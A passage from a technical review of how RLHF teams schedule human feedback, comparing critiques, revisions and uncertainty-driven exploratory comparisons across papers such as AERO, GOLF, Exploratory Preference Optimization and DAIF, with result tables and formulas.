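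The human text appears to help a good deal. On 49 examples that the researchers had checked by hand, GPT-5 mini correctly judged 86% of the critiques when it compared them with the human version, and 49% without it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 92% and 73%. With only 49 examples, a few different answers would shift these numbers noticeably, but the gap is wide.

The researchers then trained two reward models, of seven and eight billion parameters, each with and without the bonus. From about the 70th training step, the versions trained with the bonus stayed ahead on the validation set. Both versions learned from the same comparisons, so the critiques were an extra expense, and the result doesn't show whether spending the same money on more comparisons would have worked as well. The critiques in HelpSteer3 also often contrast the two outputs, so they aren't purely critiques of a single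 output.

Wang and colleagues regard the cost of human critiques as the main obstacle, so they train an additional model on a small set of them to predict the bonus for comparisons without human critiques. They report results comparable to using human critiques throughout. They have to keep updating this model because the reward model's own critiques change during training, but the human critiques can stay the same as long as the outputs do. In a full RLHF run, the policy's outputs would also change, so a team that had spent its whole critique budget in the first month could not collect critiques of newer faults.

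### Training the policy on its revisions

Song and colleagues tested their methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with the much larger Qwen3-235B as the critic. The scores below are for first attempts without critique. Puzzle and maths scores are percentages of correct answers, and an AI judge scores the stories from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
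|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (grid puzzle) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains are largest on puzzles that the untrained policy almost never solved, and small on MATH500, where it solved more than a third of the problems. Song and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how closely the training tasks match the test. More relevant to timing, they argue that if the policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, estimating even one component of the update from rewards alone takes on the order of a thousand attempts, whereas every failure can yield a critique. Their proof assumes a simplified policy and a fixed set of attempts, so it applies only to the beginning of training.

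To check that the content of the critique mattered, they replaced the critique with only a statement of whether the answer was correct. Learning from revisions then worked much less well. But the special methods were not always necessary. On Binary Matrix, ordinary reinforcement learning that kept the critique in the conversation reached 95%, though on Knights and Knaves it was no better than rewards alone.

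*Critique-GRPO*, the 2025 paper whose proof came up earlier, also trains the policy on revisions. It builds on GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt, then makes the above-average ones more likely and the rest less likely. Critique-GRPO adds a critic that explains what went wrong. The policy then revises its answers and trains on both the originals and the revisions.

Huang and colleagues used this method as a baseline for their own and found that it added little. Qwen-3-8B trained with it scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 55.1% with GRPO without critiques. On the 2025 edition, the scores were 37.9% and 38.0%. The smaller Qwen-3-4B gained more on the 2024 problems, rising from 42.7% to 45.7%. On five tests of chat and writing, Qwen-3-8B averaged 67.0 with or without critiques. Researchers proposing a rival method have less reason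 to tune a baseline carefully, but these results make it hard to assume that adding critiques to reinforcement learning reliably helps enough to justify the extra work.

The "critiques" in these experiments also deserve caution, because none of them depended on a rater noticing anything. In the maths runs, Huang and colleagues told the policy that its answer was wrong and gave it the correct one, because accurate remarks on individual steps are hard to produce. For instruction-following tasks, Python functions checked each constraint and returned the result in words.

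### When language feedback is no harder to learn from than reward

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* introduces the transfer eluder dimension and studies a learner that picks an output and receives feedback in words but never sees the reward. The learner considers a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a reward to every output. It also has a verifier, a function that returns zero if the feedback fits a hypothesis and a penalty of up to one if it doesn't. For example, the feedback "you left out the day" doesn't fit the hypothesis that only the tone of a notice matters.

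The transfer eluder dimension is roughly the number of times a learner can still be surprised about the reward as it receives feedback. More precisely, it is the length of the longest possible sequence of outputs in which every output is new. An output is new if two hypotheses can both fit the feedback on earlier outputs almost perfectly and still predict clearly different rewards for it. The ordinary eluder dimension is the same count for a learner that sees numerical rewards instead of verbal feedback.

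The theorem states that the count for language is never larger than the count for rewards, provided that the feedback is discriminative. For some constant C, any two hypotheses η and η′ and any output a must satisfy

$$\left(r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)\right)^2 \le C \cdot (\text{average extra penalty of } \eta' \text{ when } \eta \text{ is true})$$

where r is the reward under each hypothesis, and the extra penalty is measured against the best-fitting hypothesis. In words, whenever a false hypothesis gets a reward wrong, the remarks must contradict it on average, and more strongly the bigger the error.

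If an output is new to the learner that reads remarks, then two hypotheses fit the earlier remarks but disagree about this output. By the condition, these hypotheses must also nearly agree on the earlier rewards, so the output would also be new to a learner that had seen those rewards. Every sequence that counts for language therefore counts for rewards too, so the longest sequence for language can't be longer than the longest for rewards.

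A rater can easily break the condition. If residents care about both the day and the tone but the rater comments only on tone, none of the comments will contradict a hypothesis that ignores the day. The paper also assumes that the true hypothesis is in the set and fits the feedback best on average. A rater who consistently praises confident notices that contain wrong hours would violate this assumption.

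The paper also works out how much different kinds of feedback save when the learner must find a hidden chain of reasoning steps. The last column leaves out constants and supposes five steps with ten options each:

| Feedback | Growth with L steps and S options per step | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is correct | S to the power L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
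| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The complete solution | Constant | 1 |

Most of the saving comes from locating the fault, which favours short, specific remarks. Writing a correction takes more skill and adds much less to the saving in absolute terms.

A team can't use the measure to decide how many critiques to buy. The researchers note that nobody can estimate it directly for a language model. It can also be infinite on an easy problem, for instance when the feedback identifies the best output but contains no information about the rewards of the others. Their experiments used Battleship and Minesweeper, with a language model that reasoned from feedback in its prompt, without weight updates.

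### How critiques widen exploration

Critiques and exploration overlap even when a schedule puts critiques first and exploration later, because a critique can lead the policy to outputs that it would almost never have sampled. Reinforcement learning needs such outputs on hard prompts. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If GRPO samples eight answers and all of them are wrong, each reward equals the group's average and the policy learns nothing. If one correct answer replaces a wrong one, the average becomes 1/8. The correct answer then gets a weight of +7/8 and each wrong one −1/8, so training makes the correct answer more likely.

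Huang and colleagues tested whether critiques could provide the missing answer. They selected 500 maths problems that Qwen-3-8B had failed in all four of its attempts, and let it try each problem four more times with different help:

| What the policy received | Problems with at least one correct revision | Correct revisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| Only the news that its answer was wrong | 0% | 0% |
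| Its other failed attempts | 18.8% | 6.7% |
| A critique from Qwen3-235B | 27.6% | 17.0% |
| Both the critique and the failed attempts | 30.4% | 17.6% |

In the first row, four more attempts without real help solved nothing, which rules out luck. However, the critic was about 30 times the size of the policy and may have supplied mathematics that the policy lacked. Human raters can do this only for problems they can solve themselves. Even with these critiques, 83% of the revisions were wrong, which is a serious risk for a team that records every revision as the winner of a comparison.

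This test involved no training. In their training method, GOLF, the policy revises its failed answers using the critiques and its other failed attempts. GOLF then adds one successful revision to the group, but by default only if all the original answers failed. Adding the best revision to every group gave clearly worse results. With Qwen-3-8B, GOLF averaged 69.3 on the chat and writing tests, compared with 67.1 for the best rival. It matched the final score of a version without critiques in less than half as many training steps, although each step also required extra revisions and calls to the critic. On competition maths, the trained policy solved more problems than the GRPO version even when both had 128 attempts at each, which suggests that it had learned a wider range of solutions.

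The rule about adding revisions may be more useful than the averages for planning a feedback budget, because it directs critiques to prompts on which the policy always fails. Some prompts need no critique even in the first week of training, and the policy can still fail every time on others in the last month.

In the maths experiments, a program could check whether a surprising new answer was correct. In RLHF on tenants' notices, a surprising new notice has to be scored by the reward model, which was trained on few judgments of anything similar. Critiques that lead the policy to produce new kinds of notice can therefore create the uncertainty that exploratory queries are meant to reduce. A team that puts off all exploratory queries until the critique phase ends would depend heavily on the reward model's scores during the period when they are least reliable.

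### Choosing which behaviour to have critiqued

A team can also pick outputs because it expects critiques of them to be informative. Cui and Niekum do this in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* with ARC, the robot method mentioned earlier. They wanted an alternative to asking people for the right action in one uncertain situation after another, which can take many labels.

ARC applies expected information gain to critiques. For each trajectory (a sequence of movements) that the robot could show, it averages the gain over the ways a person might divide the trajectory into good and bad segments. The robot performs the trajectory with the highest average, and the person marks only the points where good behaviour turns bad or bad behaviour turns good. As *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) points out, a few marks can label many movements, but the person needs an interface that displays the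 trajectory.

Considering all these possible critiques is slow, because even a trajectory of eight movements, each either good or bad, allows 256 labellings. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares ARC with a faster method, ActiveVaR, which looks for places where the robot's current policy might do badly. It draws many plausible reward functions and, for every possible starting point, calculates how much the policy would lose under each function compared with the best policy for that function. It then picks the starting point where the 95th percentile of this loss is highest, runs the current policy from there and asks for a critique.

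The researchers tested both methods on simulated grids of 64 squares with randomly generated rewards, so the critic was presumably a program. ARC learned the most from each critique, followed by ActiveVaR and then random starting points. But ARC took an average of 866 seconds to choose each trajectory, while ActiveVaR took a hundredth of a second. ARC would need a full day to choose 100 trajectories, and it can't plan them all in advance because each choice depends on the previous answers. If a person has to wait by the robot, giving ActiveVaR extra critiques takes less of their time than waiting for ARC. ARC makes more sense when an expert's time is very expensive and the robot can do its calculations overnight.

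## Using exploratory queries as outputs improve

Once obvious faults become rare, the critiques-first schedule shifts feedback to exploratory queries, which for language models are usually comparisons. Simulations suggest that choosing the pairs well saves a large share of the labels. It is less clear that a team should wait until late in training to explore, because exploration begins almost immediately in these simulations.

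### One exploratory round

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, run each round on a batch of 64 prompts:

1. The policy writes 16 outputs for each prompt. It draws every token from the five most probable ones, so the outputs differ.
2. The reward model scores each output 101 times, using 101 small networks called heads. The main head provides the score that will train the policy. The other 100 provide alternative scores, and their disagreement estimates the epistemic uncertainty.
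3. Sixteen outputs make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the algorithm computes 100 probabilities that the first output would win, one per alternative head, and selects the pair for which these probabilities have the highest variance.
4. A rater compares the two outputs.
5. The reward model learns from the 64 answers, the policy learns from the reward model, and the next round starts with the updated policy.

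The extra heads make the reward model an epistemic neural network, whose scores depend on an index that selects one of many plausible reward functions. Each head sums the outputs of a fixed random network and a trained one. Training brings the heads' scores closer together on outputs like those raters have judged, while the fixed random networks keep the scores different on other outputs. All the heads share one nine-billion-parameter language model and add well under 5% to its size.

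The variance works much like expected information gain, since it is zero when every head predicts that the two responses are equally likely to be preferred. For a prompt to classify a comment about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative, the pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which differ only in wording. The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the rater has to choose between two different answers.

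To update the policy, the algorithm takes the main head's probability that an output beats its partner and adjusts the output's own probability in proportion to

$$P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where ε is a small positive number. Without ε, an output with a 90% chance of winning gets a weight of +0.4 and its partner −0.4. If ε were 0.01, the weights would be +0.41 and −0.39. Earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches, and this slight push towards whatever the policy writes prevented that. The policy also trains on pairs that no rater has judged, including pairs from a second batch of 64 prompts. The 64 answers therefore have a wide influence, and so do the reward model's errors.

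### Which pair to ask about

The approach goes back to *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which compared four ways of picking two outputs from a language model:

| Method | How it picks the pair |
|---|---|
| Passive exploration | It takes two random outputs. |
| Boltzmann exploration | It samples two of 100 outputs, favouring high estimated rewards and ignoring uncertainty. |
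| Infomax | It takes the pair, among 100 outputs, whose predicted winner varies most across the heads. |
| Double Thompson sampling | It draws two heads at random and takes the output that each one scores highest. |

Suppose a reward model has 20 heads and the policy has written four notices. Notice A gets the top score from 12 heads, B from seven, C from one and D from none. Double Thompson sampling draws a head, takes its top-scoring notice, then keeps drawing heads until one gives a different notice the top score. It chooses the pair A and B roughly 85% of the time, and it normally doesn't choose D. Infomax might choose C and D if the heads disagree most about that pair, even though neither is likely to be the best notice. Dwaracherla and colleagues consider infomax's main weakness to be that it uses queries on outputs that earlier answers have already ruled out.

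In the experiment, double Thompson sampling needed the fewest comparisons, and its advantage over random pairs was large at high performance. Boltzmann exploration did best among the methods without uncertainty estimates but remained far behind. The agents sent comparisons in batches of 32 to a reward model that stood in for human raters. The language model, Gemini Nano, never changed. It generated 100 outputs for each answer, and the learned reward model selected one, so the experiment tested how well the reward model learned rather than a full RLHF loop.

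The 2026 algorithm trains the policy and uses the infomax rule. Asghari and colleagues don't compare it with double Thompson sampling, so it is unclear which would perform better when the policy is being trained. The weakness of infomax may matter less as the policy improves, since a good policy produces fewer outputs that can already be ruled out as the best.

### What was measured and what was projected

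Asghari and colleagues started from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters that had learned from example answers but had not been through RLHF. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, took the place of raters. It computed the Bradley–Terry probability for each pair and drew a random answer from it. Of 202,000 prompts on writing, coding, maths and other subjects, 200,000 were for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The experiment compared four algorithms:

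| Algorithm | Source of the outputs | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting policy throughout | Random |
| Periodic RLHF | A policy retrained after every 400 batches | Random |
| Online RLHF | A policy updated after every batch | Random |
| Information-directed exploration | A policy updated after every batch | Highest variance |

Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The researchers describe this as more than a tenfold gain in data efficiency, and they say earlier work achieved gains of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts.

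The tenfold figure was measured, but it combines at least two improvements. Offline RLHF chooses pairs differently from the exploring algorithm, and it never collects judgments on the improved policy. Using online RLHF with random pairs as the baseline isolates the effect of exploration. The paper plots this baseline's win rate but doesn't state how many comparisons exploration saves against it. A team would need that number to decide whether to build an ensemble.

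The paper also predicts a thousandfold gain, with one million comparisons doing the work of one billion. That is a projection from a curve fitted to the results:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

Here w is the win rate after n comparisons, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. Both curves approach 100%, but the one with the larger b does so faster. If exploration has the larger b, the ratio between the numbers of comparisons the two algorithms need to reach the same win rate grows as a power of n, so the formula guarantees an ever-growing gain. One billion comparisons is 5,000 times the 200,000 behind the measured result, and the experiment does not show that either curve keeps its shape that far.

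The simulated raters also made exploration easier than human raters would. Their mistakes followed the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learning algorithm assumed, and they had no fatigue or lasting differences in taste. The same simulator then judged the final outputs, so the win rates measure how well those outputs matched the simulator's preferences.

### Keeping queries close to the current policy

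A reward model can be very uncertain about outputs that no longer matter. Suppose the policy has learned to include the day and the hours in every notice. The reward model's heads may still give conflicting predictions when comparing two notices that lack both, but a rater's answer would hardly change what the policy does next. Researchers use the term query-policy misalignment for queries that reduce uncertainty about outputs the policy has stopped producing or never produced.

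Drawing the candidates from the latest policy largely avoids the problem, and in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* all the algorithms that did so at some point in training outperformed offline RLHF. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic RLHF, which collected 25,600 comparisons before each update, gives better results with shorter intervals but then requires more rounds of training from scratch. Their online algorithm avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing models after every 64 comparisons.

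A team that receives its labels in weekly batches has to choose a whole week's pairs with one version of the reward model. Many of those pairs may address the same uncertainty in the reward model, and by the end of the week some of the labels will be for outputs that the next policy won't produce. Once a team starts using exploratory queries, it may therefore be worth paying extra for smaller, more frequent batches.

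Following the policy too closely causes a different problem. If the policy writes a particular excellent notice once in a thousand attempts, that notice has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 samples, and no selection rule can pick an output that isn't there. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* proves that this can defeat passive exploration even when every comparison is on-policy. In its example there are only two possible outputs, and the starting model almost never writes the better one. With constant probability, the policy stays well short of the best for at least

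$$\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

rounds, where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near the starting model. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. Li and Yan report that the best values for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02, though the same β can be strong or weak depending on the scale of the rewards.

### Optimism bonuses and their guarantees

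An optimism bonus makes the policy itself try unfamiliar outputs. The algorithm acts as if an uncertain output were as good as the evidence allows. If it is that good, the policy has found a better output, and if not, the comparison corrects the estimate.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* adds such a bonus to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In each round, one output comes from the current policy and the other from the starting model. Training then minimises

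$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i) \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_i^+)}{\pi_0(y_i^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_i^-)}{\pi_0(y_i^-)}\right)$$

where π is the new policy, π₀ the starting model, y⁺ the winner, y⁻ the loser, ỹ the output from the starting model, and σ the logistic function. The sum on the right is ordinary DPO, which raises the probability of winners relative to losers. The sum on the left is the bonus, with α as its strength. Because training minimises the whole expression, the bonus lowers the probability of the starting model's typical outputs and leaves more for everything else.

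For this algorithm, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as

$$e^{4R} \cdot \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

when smaller factors are left out. R is the reward range, and halving the permitted error takes four times as many comparisons. C, the coverability, is small if a single mixture of outputs could give reasonable probability to everything that any candidate policy might write. The guarantee holds even if the starting model rarely writes good outputs, which is its advance over passive exploration. But it still grows exponentially with the reward range.

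Li and Yan attribute this kind of exponential growth to the choice of which outputs to compare. Suppose the starting model nearly always writes a useless notice, and there are two good notices, one two points better than the other. If the algorithm always compares the current policy's notice with one from the starting model, either good notice wins, so the comparisons never show which of the two is better. With a reward range of ten, this can continue for about 11,000 rounds if the starting model writes the good notices rarely enough. The proof guarantees only a small loss, 0.01 per round, with a probability of at least 1/64.

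Drawing both outputs from the current policy can also fail. An algorithm may be optimistic about two mediocre notices because nobody has compared them with the best one. If it keeps comparing the two with each other, the uncertainty and optimism remain. In Li and Yan's example, the chance of getting stuck this way is at least 16%.

Their solution is to draw one output from the current policy and one from the previous policy, and to measure the optimistic estimates against the current policy. The opponent then improves during training, much as it does in the algorithm by Chen and colleagues. Li and Yan prove that the total regret after T rounds grows as

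$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

multiplied by factors that are polynomial in the reward range and the other parameters. When β is close to zero, the exponent is about one half, so a hundred times as many rounds produces about ten times the regret. At β = 1, it is two thirds.

A team can't use the result directly to decide how many labels to buy. It covers a setting without prompts and with a fixed list of possible outputs, and at β = 0 one term of the bound grows with the square of the number of outputs. A language model can write so many outputs that the bound is useless if taken literally. The practical lesson of Li and Yan's examples is to avoid comparing an improved policy with a fixed, much weaker opponent. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* doesn't support that lesson, because its second output always comes from the fixed starting model and its guarantee extends to any other fixed source.

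The penalty for leaving the starting model also limits what optimism can do. Li and Yan use the standard result that, for estimated rewards r, the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If two unfamiliar outputs have the same optimistic estimate, the policy will still favour the one the starting model wrote more often. With β = 1, a bonus of five points makes an output about 148 times as likely relative to the others, but an output that the starting model writes once in a billion attempts will still be very rare. Even with a bonus in the reward, the policy can therefore keep producing outputs it would have tried anyway, unless β is small or the bonus explicitly offsets the starting model's probabilities.

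### When a query is worth sending

The methods so far choose a pair for each prompt but spend a comparison on every prompt. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, also decide which prompts need a rater at all. Their reward model has 20 heads, and the policy writes 20 outputs for each of 128 prompts per round. Each head's highest-scoring output counts as its vote, and the disagreement is the entropy of the votes:

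$$-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where p_j is the share of votes for output j. If all 20 heads vote for the same notice, the entropy is zero. The split of 12, seven and one described above gives 0.82. In a detailed check of one run, the median was 0.41, and at least a tenth of prompts had unanimous votes.

In each batch, the algorithm finds the threshold that best separates high entropies from low ones. Prompts with entropy above the threshold go to a rater. For these, the algorithm picks one output by Thompson sampling and pairs it with the output whose score relative to the first varies most across the heads. For prompts below the threshold, the algorithm selects the pair of outputs that the reward model can rank most confidently and uses that ranking as a synthetic label. The policy learns from both kinds of label, but the reward model learns only from the rater's.

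A filter also removes pairs to which the individual heads assign probabilities of roughly 0.29 to 0.71, since these near-even pairs offer little information gain.

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with three other methods. Online DPO collects a comparison of two random outputs for every prompt. SEA, the method in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), combines Thompson sampling with a similar ensemble and some synthetic labels, but doesn't use disagreement to decide which prompts go to the rater. COPO, which Singhal and colleagues adapted to this setting, adds an optimism bonus to DPO that favours outputs unlike those seen before. The scores below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The number of labels is in brackets.

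| Policy | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 12.5% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 38.9% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used about half as many labels as online DPO and COPO and scored higher than both in every comparison, though its lead over COPO on Llama 3.2 1B is too small to be conclusive. On the two Llama models, it scored nearly the same as SEA with fewer labels. But on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the eight-billion-parameter policy's style-corrected score was 17.0% before any of this training and 17.2% after AERO. The margin of error was more than a point, so the improvement may be specific to prompts like those in AlpacaEval.

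The most useful control sent the same share of prompts to the rater but picked them at random. AERO had a higher average win rate than this control at every number of labels, and did better overall in all three paired runs. This shows that disagreement helps find the prompts where a label is most valuable, and that the savings don't come only from asking less often.

The threshold seems to send too many prompts for labeling. In single runs with Llama 3.2 1B, sending only the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement used 10,400 labels and gave a final win rate of 66.2% over the starting policy. AERO reached about 64% with roughly 27,000 labels, and sending 65% of prompts gave 66.8% with 39,800. Differences of one or two points may be chance, but nearly quadrupling the number of labels barely changed the win rate. The same reward model provided the labels and judged the results, so a team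 would want to check them with independent raters before cutting its queries this much.

Synthetic labels contain errors and require extra compute. In an audit of 6,381 of them, the simulated rater agreed with 76.4%. For the three runs with Llama 3.2 1B, AERO used about 160 GPU-hours, against 67 for online DPO, and saved 110,000 labels, or about 1,200 per extra GPU-hour. That is worthwhile at almost any price for human labels, although generating 20 outputs per prompt takes far more compute with a large policy. The simulated rater also always gave the same answer to the same pair. Real raters would be less consistent, which would make both the ensemble and the audit noisier.

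### Does exploration belong late?

If exploratory queries are most valuable late in training, their advantage over random ones should grow as comparisons accumulate. AERO's results and those of *Exploratory Preference Optimization* include scores at three points in training. The table gives the lead over passive DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points:

| Method and policy | First checkpoint | Second | Third |
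|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory Preference Optimization, Llama 3 8B | −1.1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| COPO, Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| COPO, Llama 3.2 1B | −0.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| COPO, Llama 3 8B | +1.6 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| SEA, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.0 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| SEA, Llama 3.2 1B | +1.4 | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| SEA, Llama 3 8B | +3.6 | +2.6 | +3.9 |
| AERO, Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.1 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| AERO, Llama 3.2 1B | +1.0 | +0.6 | +2.9 |
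| AERO, Llama 3 8B | +3.6 | +1.4 | +3.9 |

Eight of the ten leads are larger at the third checkpoint than at the first, while COPO's leads on the other two policies shrink and end below zero. This weakly supports exploring late. COPO, SEA and AERO share the same baseline runs, most of the scores come from single runs, and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* warns that two runs of the same method can differ by three or four points. For Llama 3.2 1B, much of the late increase comes from online DPO getting worse between the second and third checkpoints. SEA and AERO also had synthetic labels, so their leads don't measure the effect of query choice alone.

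A policy that has explored from the beginning still benefits from its early queries in the last round, so a late lead doesn't show that the late queries produced it. For *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, some delay is inevitable because both methods collect comparisons of outputs from the same starting model in the first round, and the bonus can change what raters see only from the second round on.

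Disagreement among the heads of AERO's ensemble is more direct evidence. It might be expected to rise if exploration became more valuable over time, and it should fall if the reward model were running out of things to learn. Average vote entropy stayed nearly flat, at 0.44 in the first third of training, 0.51 in the middle and 0.49 at the end. The number of prompts AERO sends to the rater can't show whether exploration became more valuable, because the algorithm sets a new threshold for each batch and would send some prompts even if disagreement had fallen everywhere.

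The filter for toss-ups rejected the most prompts immediately after it came into use, and rejections settled at five to ten per round by about round 30 of 500. This fits the critiques-first schedule badly, because that schedule is based on the assumption that outputs become harder to tell apart as the policy improves, which should make the filter reject more over time. Singhal and colleagues attribute the result to a better-trained reward model and to a policy whose outputs it can separate more easily. The result applies to a small policy, and the filter drops a prompt only if no eligible pair passes, but it suggests that a team can often find a clear comparison late in training by generating enough candidates.

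The other experiments don't settle when to use exploratory queries. Asghari and colleagues project a gain over offline RLHF that rises with the number of comparisons, but offline data grow stale as training proceeds. They don't give figures for how the gain over random on-policy pairs changes. In the small experiment by Cercola and colleagues, by contrast, exploration helped less once the reward model had more data. Testing the claim requires comparing a run that explores only early with one that explores only late, using the same number of queries, and none of these papers does this.

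The case for a short delay is stronger. Heads with random starting weights disagree about everything, so AERO sends every prompt to the rater for the first eight rounds before relying on their disagreement. Those rounds use 1,024 labels, less than 4% of the total for Llama 3.2 1B. Singhal and colleagues didn't test other lengths, so the right delay could be shorter or longer, but their results give no reason to postpone exploration for half the run.

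## Deciding when to switch: fixed order, assignment by item and adaptive choice

A team that wants both critiques and exploratory queries needs a rule for switching between them. The simplest rule is a fixed order, set before any feedback arrives. Alternatively, the team can sort its prompts by some measurement and request a different type of feedback for each group, or have an algorithm estimate before each request which type would be most informative. Researchers have tried all three approaches, mostly on simulated robots or with AI-generated feedback.

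### A fixed order

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, describe DemPref, a method for robots that always collects demonstrations before comparisons:

1. A person shows the robot how to do the task, for example by steering its arm to a goal.
2. The algorithm treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance from an obstacle. It gives a higher probability to weights under which the demonstrations earn a high reward.
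3. It asks for comparisons, choosing each by expected information gain minus cost, and updates the probabilities after every answer until no comparison is worth asking for.

The paper proves that collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse. The robot ends up with the same demonstrations in either order, because it has no influence on what the person shows. But the algorithm chooses the comparisons, and it chooses better ones if it has already seen the demonstrations. This argument is rigorous for a single comparison but less so for a series, because DemPref picks each comparison without planning ahead, and the best next question isn't always the best start to a series.

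Bıyık and colleagues extend the result to any passive source of information followed by an active one. Critiques of random outputs are close to a passive source, since the reward model doesn't affect which outputs the rater sees, and comparisons chosen for uncertainty are an active one. The theorem is the best formal support for putting critiques first. However, it assumes that passive feedback is equally useful whenever it arrives, which isn't true in RLHF, where early critiques cover only the faults that appear early in training. It also doesn't apply if an algorithm selects the outputs to criticise, because both sources are then active. Bıyık and colleagues don't determine the best order for several active sources, but they suggest that it may depend on how informative and costly each one is.

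The researchers tested the order in four simulated tasks, with one demonstration, up to 15 comparisons and 100 runs of each arrangement. Putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but only slightly. Leaving it out made the results much worse, especially when there were few comparisons. In another test, one demonstration and ten comparisons let a robot estimate the reward as well as 30 comparisons alone did in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a reaching task. The demonstration thus replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons.

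Additional demonstrations didn't always help. In the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one. The poor demonstrations led the algorithm to assign high probability to the wrong weights, which the comparisons then had to correct. A fixed order includes no check for this problem, so a team that schedules 5,000 critiques before its first exploratory query should check the critiques' quality well before the last one arrives.

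Fifteen people also trained a physical robot arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the arm significantly better at the task when it was trained with comparisons, and they preferred that system, though they didn't find it easier to use. Each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate. These results support combining demonstrations with comparisons, but the evidence about their order comes entirely from simulation.

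### A type of feedback for each prompt

The plan to use critiques on easy items and comparisons on hard ones has its closest precedent in Diverse AI Feedback (DAIF), a 2025 method for language models. Yu, Lin and colleagues, in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, took 10,000 prompts from each of three datasets, covering questions, dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. The policy was Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model from 2023, and GPT-3.5 acted as the rater. The method works as follows:

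1. The policy answers every prompt once, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. The team ranks the prompts by the perplexity of these answers and divides them into three equal groups.
3. In the group with the lowest perplexity, GPT-3.5 suggests improvements and the policy revises its own answer. In the middle group, GPT-3.5 writes the improved answer itself. In the highest group, the policy writes two new answers and GPT-3.5 picks the better one.
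4. All the feedback becomes comparisons. A revised or rewritten answer automatically counts as better than the original.

The reward model never sees the text of a critique, and nobody checks that a revision is an improvement.

Yu and colleagues trained the policy in two ways. They fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained the policy on its scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using 30,000 more prompts. They also trained directly on the comparisons with DPO. OpenAssist, a separate reward model with 6.9 billion parameters, scored the results on 3,000 new prompts, and GPT-4 rated them from 1 to 5:

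| Feedback | OpenAssist, PPO | OpenAssist, DPO | GPT-4, PPO | GPT-4, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 0.456 | 0.456 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Critiques only | 0.683 | 0.689 | 3.58 | 3.68 |
| Refinements only | 0.708 | 0.694 | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| Comparisons only | 0.731 | 0.798 | 3.83 | 3.78 |
| A random type for each prompt | 0.695 | 0.724 | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| All three types for each prompt | 0.662 | 0.671 | 3.56 | 3.59 |
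| DAIF | 0.836 | 1.010 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

DAIF had the best average by every measure. Yu and colleagues credit the diversity of the feedback, but the random mixture's results contradict this. With PPO, the three single types averaged 0.707 on OpenAssist, and the random mixture scored 0.695. With DPO, the figures were 0.727 and 0.724. Mixing types at random therefore did about as well as the average of the single types. Collecting all three types for every prompt used three times as much feedback and did worse than any single type.

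This is evidence against a constant mixture, at least when one AI model supplies all the feedback. It only weakly tests Metz and colleagues' argument that blended feedback types correct one another's biases, because GPT-3.5 probably had many of the same biases in all three roles.

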